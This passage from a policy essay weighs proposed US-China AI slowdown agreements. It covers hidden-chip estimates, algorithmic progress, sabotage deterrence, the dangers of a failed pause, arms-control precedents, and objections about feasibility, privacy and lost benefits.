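The group also modelled how many chips China could hide, and a reader's comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes the result from the group's notes. A competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5% figure probably comes from subtracting the top of that range from 100%. The range is an 80% interval, so under the model there is roughly a 10% chance that China could hide more.

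The notes give the figure as a share of the world's computing power, of which China has perhaps 8–12%. If China hid 1.4% of the world's total, it would be hiding 12–18% of its own. Astral Codex Ten instead treats the figure as a share of China's chips, and infers that the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of them.

Smuggling is a rough test of how well outsiders can trace chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, enough for a few hundred H100s. Inspectors with the manufacturers'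 records should do much better than journalists. Many smuggled chips are presumably in large data centres, and a Chinese government that wanted an agreement could declare them.

These numbers are compatible with the 98.5%, but mainly because the total is growing so fast. In *AI 2040*, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and even Epoch's highest estimate is less than 1% of that. Yet the remaining 1.5% would be 3 million H100-equivalents, more than all the computing power that Epoch's median implies China had at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

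In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the group behind the plan argues that a hidden AI project would probably fail. It would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and monitors would make it hard to use legal AI systems for secret research. The group gives such a project about a 10% chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

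### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

That 10% depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hidden project with a thirtieth of the leaders' computing power could match the best models from before the deal in about three years, because 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. It would take ten years if the improvement slowed to a factor of about 1.4 a year. Some new methods work only on very large clusters, which would slow the hidden project further.

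Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress. It lets computing power grow so that companies depend less on new methods, and it requires them to publish their discoveries, which reduces the reward for making them. But a hidden project can read the publications too. In a discussion of the scenario hosted by the AI Futures Project, a commenter reports that one of the authors has conceded that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

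Another commenter there doubts that regulators could do more than halve the pace. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, after which its model seems slightly cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and no president wants a crisis over it, so the effective limit rises without anyone openly breaking the agreement.

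MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from undermining a limit on computing operations. Without such a ban, the limit is risky partly because progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' progress from a single invention. But a research ban is much harder to verify than a ban on large clusters, because a few researchers can work on an idea without a data centre.

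Cheaper hardware weakens the limits more slowly. The price of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. After ten years at that rate, the equivalent of MIRI's 16 chips would cost about $14,000 instead of $500,000, and far more people could afford to break the rule. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and laptops, so these are less of a worry at first. If consumer hardware seemed likely to double, the plan would tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI.

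The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach because arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and the contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against relying on chip counts, because the same chip can serve customers or train a dangerous model. Both designs therefore include checks on what the chips are doing. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. If so, the promise to keep humans in military decisions would be harder to check than a limit on training runs.

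### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could hold rivals back without a treaty. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a country that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead in AI would disrupt the rival's project, first by covertly spoiling its training runs and if necessary by destroying its data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would try for such a lead. Countries would need only good spies and a believable threat, not a system for licensing data centres.

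*To MAIM or Not to MAIM* calls MAIM unrealistic and warns that the AI race gives countries more reason to strike first. It recommends making AI systems harder to knock out, which would reduce the temptation to strike early but also weaken the threat that MAIM depends on.

A government would also have trouble knowing when to act. Both nuclear powers know that radar can detect a missile launch. In AI, the warning would come from experts who disagree about how close a system is to superintelligence. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, but one that acts on a false alarm will have attacked a nuclear-armed rival over a harmless data centre. Hacking a training run to spoil it is less provocative than a missile strike, but the victim may not know how far the sabotage will go.

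Plan A tries to keep such an attack from starting a war by moving the targets to other countries. Forethought still doubts that the threat would work. Detection might take days, during which a cheat could copy its new model elsewhere and prepare to defend its data centres. The target country would then have to choose to retaliate, and Forethought expects the plan to fail at that step.

Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but under a slowdown agreement it would deter countries from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and both countries would lose much of their economies. China would also be further behind in the race that followed. In the scenario's version of 2040, the United States has about 1.8 times China's computing power. Once both have lost their exposed data centres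 and fall back on older chips in protected storage, the United States has ten times as much as China. China would retaliate only if it feared superintelligence more than losing the race.

Forethought suggests taking the decision away from humans and programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable but mistakes much more harmful. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have an almost 10% chance of at least one over a decade.

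### Racing after a failed pause

When a slowdown fails, developers can resume with far more computing power than they had when it began. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year during a four-year pause, there would be 3⁴, or 81, times as much at the end. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the pause would take about 17 days after it.

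The table shows how much it would help to destroy the new computing power when the deal failed. It assumes the 81-fold increase reaches the racing projects, and it leaves out any improvement in algorithms.

| Share of new computing power destroyed | What remains, compared with the start | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 times | 17 days |
| 50% | 41 times | 27 days |
| 90% | 9 times | 11 weeks |
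| 99% | 1.8 times | 8 months |
| All | the same | 1 year |

Destroying half of the computing power would make little difference. To get back most of the year, the two countries would have to destroy about 99% of it, so a few surviving sites would undo much of the benefit. They would also have to destroy the chip factories, and any robots able to rebuild them, or the computing power would soon return. Even after complete destruction, a cheat could immediately start using the techniques that governments had banned during the pause.

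In Plan A, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, faster than in this example, and then at most about twofold a year. Forethought calculates that it would rise about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take two weeks with the computing power of 2033 and less than a day with that of 2040. More companies and countries would also be able to start one.

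How much harm a failed pause does depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was almost certain to end in disaster anyway, a faster one adds little risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, a failed pause could cause one.

The failed deal also delays superintelligence by less time than the deal lasted. If the intelligence explosion would have taken a year without a deal but takes 17 days after a four-year pause, the deal has delayed superintelligence by about three years. The lost time comes from the final stage of development, when researchers could have studied the most capable systems.

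Forethought leans towards doing the reverse of Plan A at first, stopping the growth of computing power and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. The AI Futures Project prefers more chips because, unlike algorithmic discoveries, they don't leak to hidden projects. Forethought accepts that more chips could have another advantage, since larger models that reason in readable text may be easier to oversee than smaller ones whose reasoning humans cannot read.

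Governments could go further and dismantle the chip industry. A commenter on the scenario guessed that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed deal. The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could become a serious threat in a world where chips were scarce.

### How long arms control lasts

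Astral Codex Ten argues that a deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. It cites as precedents the two START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

| Agreement | Took effect | Stopped working | Years | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | December 1994 | December 2009 | 15 | Reached the end of its term |
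| New START | February 2011 | February 2023 | 12 | Russia suspended it over tensions about Ukraine |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | May 2018 | 2.3 | The United States withdrew |

Politics ended two of the three agreements early, over about 29 combined years of operation. If that rate of about one breakdown every 15 years applied to AI, a deal would have about a 50% chance of failing within ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports Plan A's own estimate, which is about a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment over ten years. The match is not strong confirmation, because there were only two breakdowns and Plan A's estimate was made with the same history in mind.

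Better verification would not have saved either deal, because neither ended over the discovery of a secret arsenal. When President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal, inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The AI Futures Project's figures suggest the same for AI, since they put political failure at about five times as likely as a successful hidden project.

The Iran deal was not a treaty, which made it quicker to reach and easier for the next president to leave. New START was a ratified treaty and lasted five times as long. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would still respect the treaty's warhead limits, and neither side could have multiplied its arsenal in a few weeks anyway. If an AI deal broke down over Taiwan, there would be much less time to repair it.

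The possibility of collapse raises the forecast in the earlier example, where a deal had a 20% chance of happening and superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 without one. If the deal was certain to hold, the total chance of superintelligence by then was 64%. Suppose instead that the deal starts at the end of 2030, has the paper's 48% chance of failing within ten years, at a constant annual risk, and leads almost immediately to superintelligence if it fails. The deal then has about a 28% chance of failing by the end of 2035, which brings the total to about 70%.

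### Objections to the plans

Friedman mainly objects that *AI 2040* assumes the political change on which its policy depends, so the story is not a test of whether the policy is feasible. Astral Codex Ten answers that governments make large changes in a crisis and use whatever plan is ready. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose reaching the treaty in stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. These replies justify preparing a plan, but not raising the estimated chance that it will be adopted.

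A critic of the AI Futures Project asks in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* how the United States and China would settle disputes. In the project's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release, Americans want to ban the technique, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The critic thinks neither country would sign a deal that offered no other procedure before they resorted to destroying each other's data centres. China might even want to trigger the destruction, for instance if its economy relied less on AI chips than America's did. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure and that even this arrangement would improve on the present. Negotiators could model at least part of a better procedure on the START treaties, which had standing commissions to discuss complaints.

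Many Americans would object to giving up their lead. In the scenario, the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80% to 35% while China's rises from 8% to 20%, and Chinese companies can read all the American research. If the deal then failed, China would be much stronger than if there had been no deal. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, though smaller than the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover. Kokotajlo wants others to catch up, because he thinks it would be terrible for a few companies or one president to control the best AI. China may also refuse to sign a deal that doesn't narrow the gap.

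The inspections could give governments dangerous power over their own citizens. The critic of Plan A notes that officials would have physical access to nearly all AI activity when people would be using AI for business, politics and everything else. Of a possible 100 billion H100-equivalents, the plan would guarantee that companies keep no record of users' conversations on only 100,000, and would give a weaker guarantee on 100 million. Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to those for addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state. That comparison works for tracking chips but not for monitoring what people ask an AI. The AI Futures Project conceded on this point that the plan would still work with far more private use and without its ban on releasing new models for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because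 without a halt perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence.

Both plans would also delay benefits, such as cures that a more capable AI might find. MIRI's treaty exempts specialised systems like self-driving cars but gives up more powerful general ones, possibly for decades. Plan A predicts a much smaller loss, because AI at the level of top human experts would still bring very fast growth and new medicines in the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten adds that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a long delay. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* grants that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, because in their view the inspections and the risk of a faster race would guard against something that was not about to happen.
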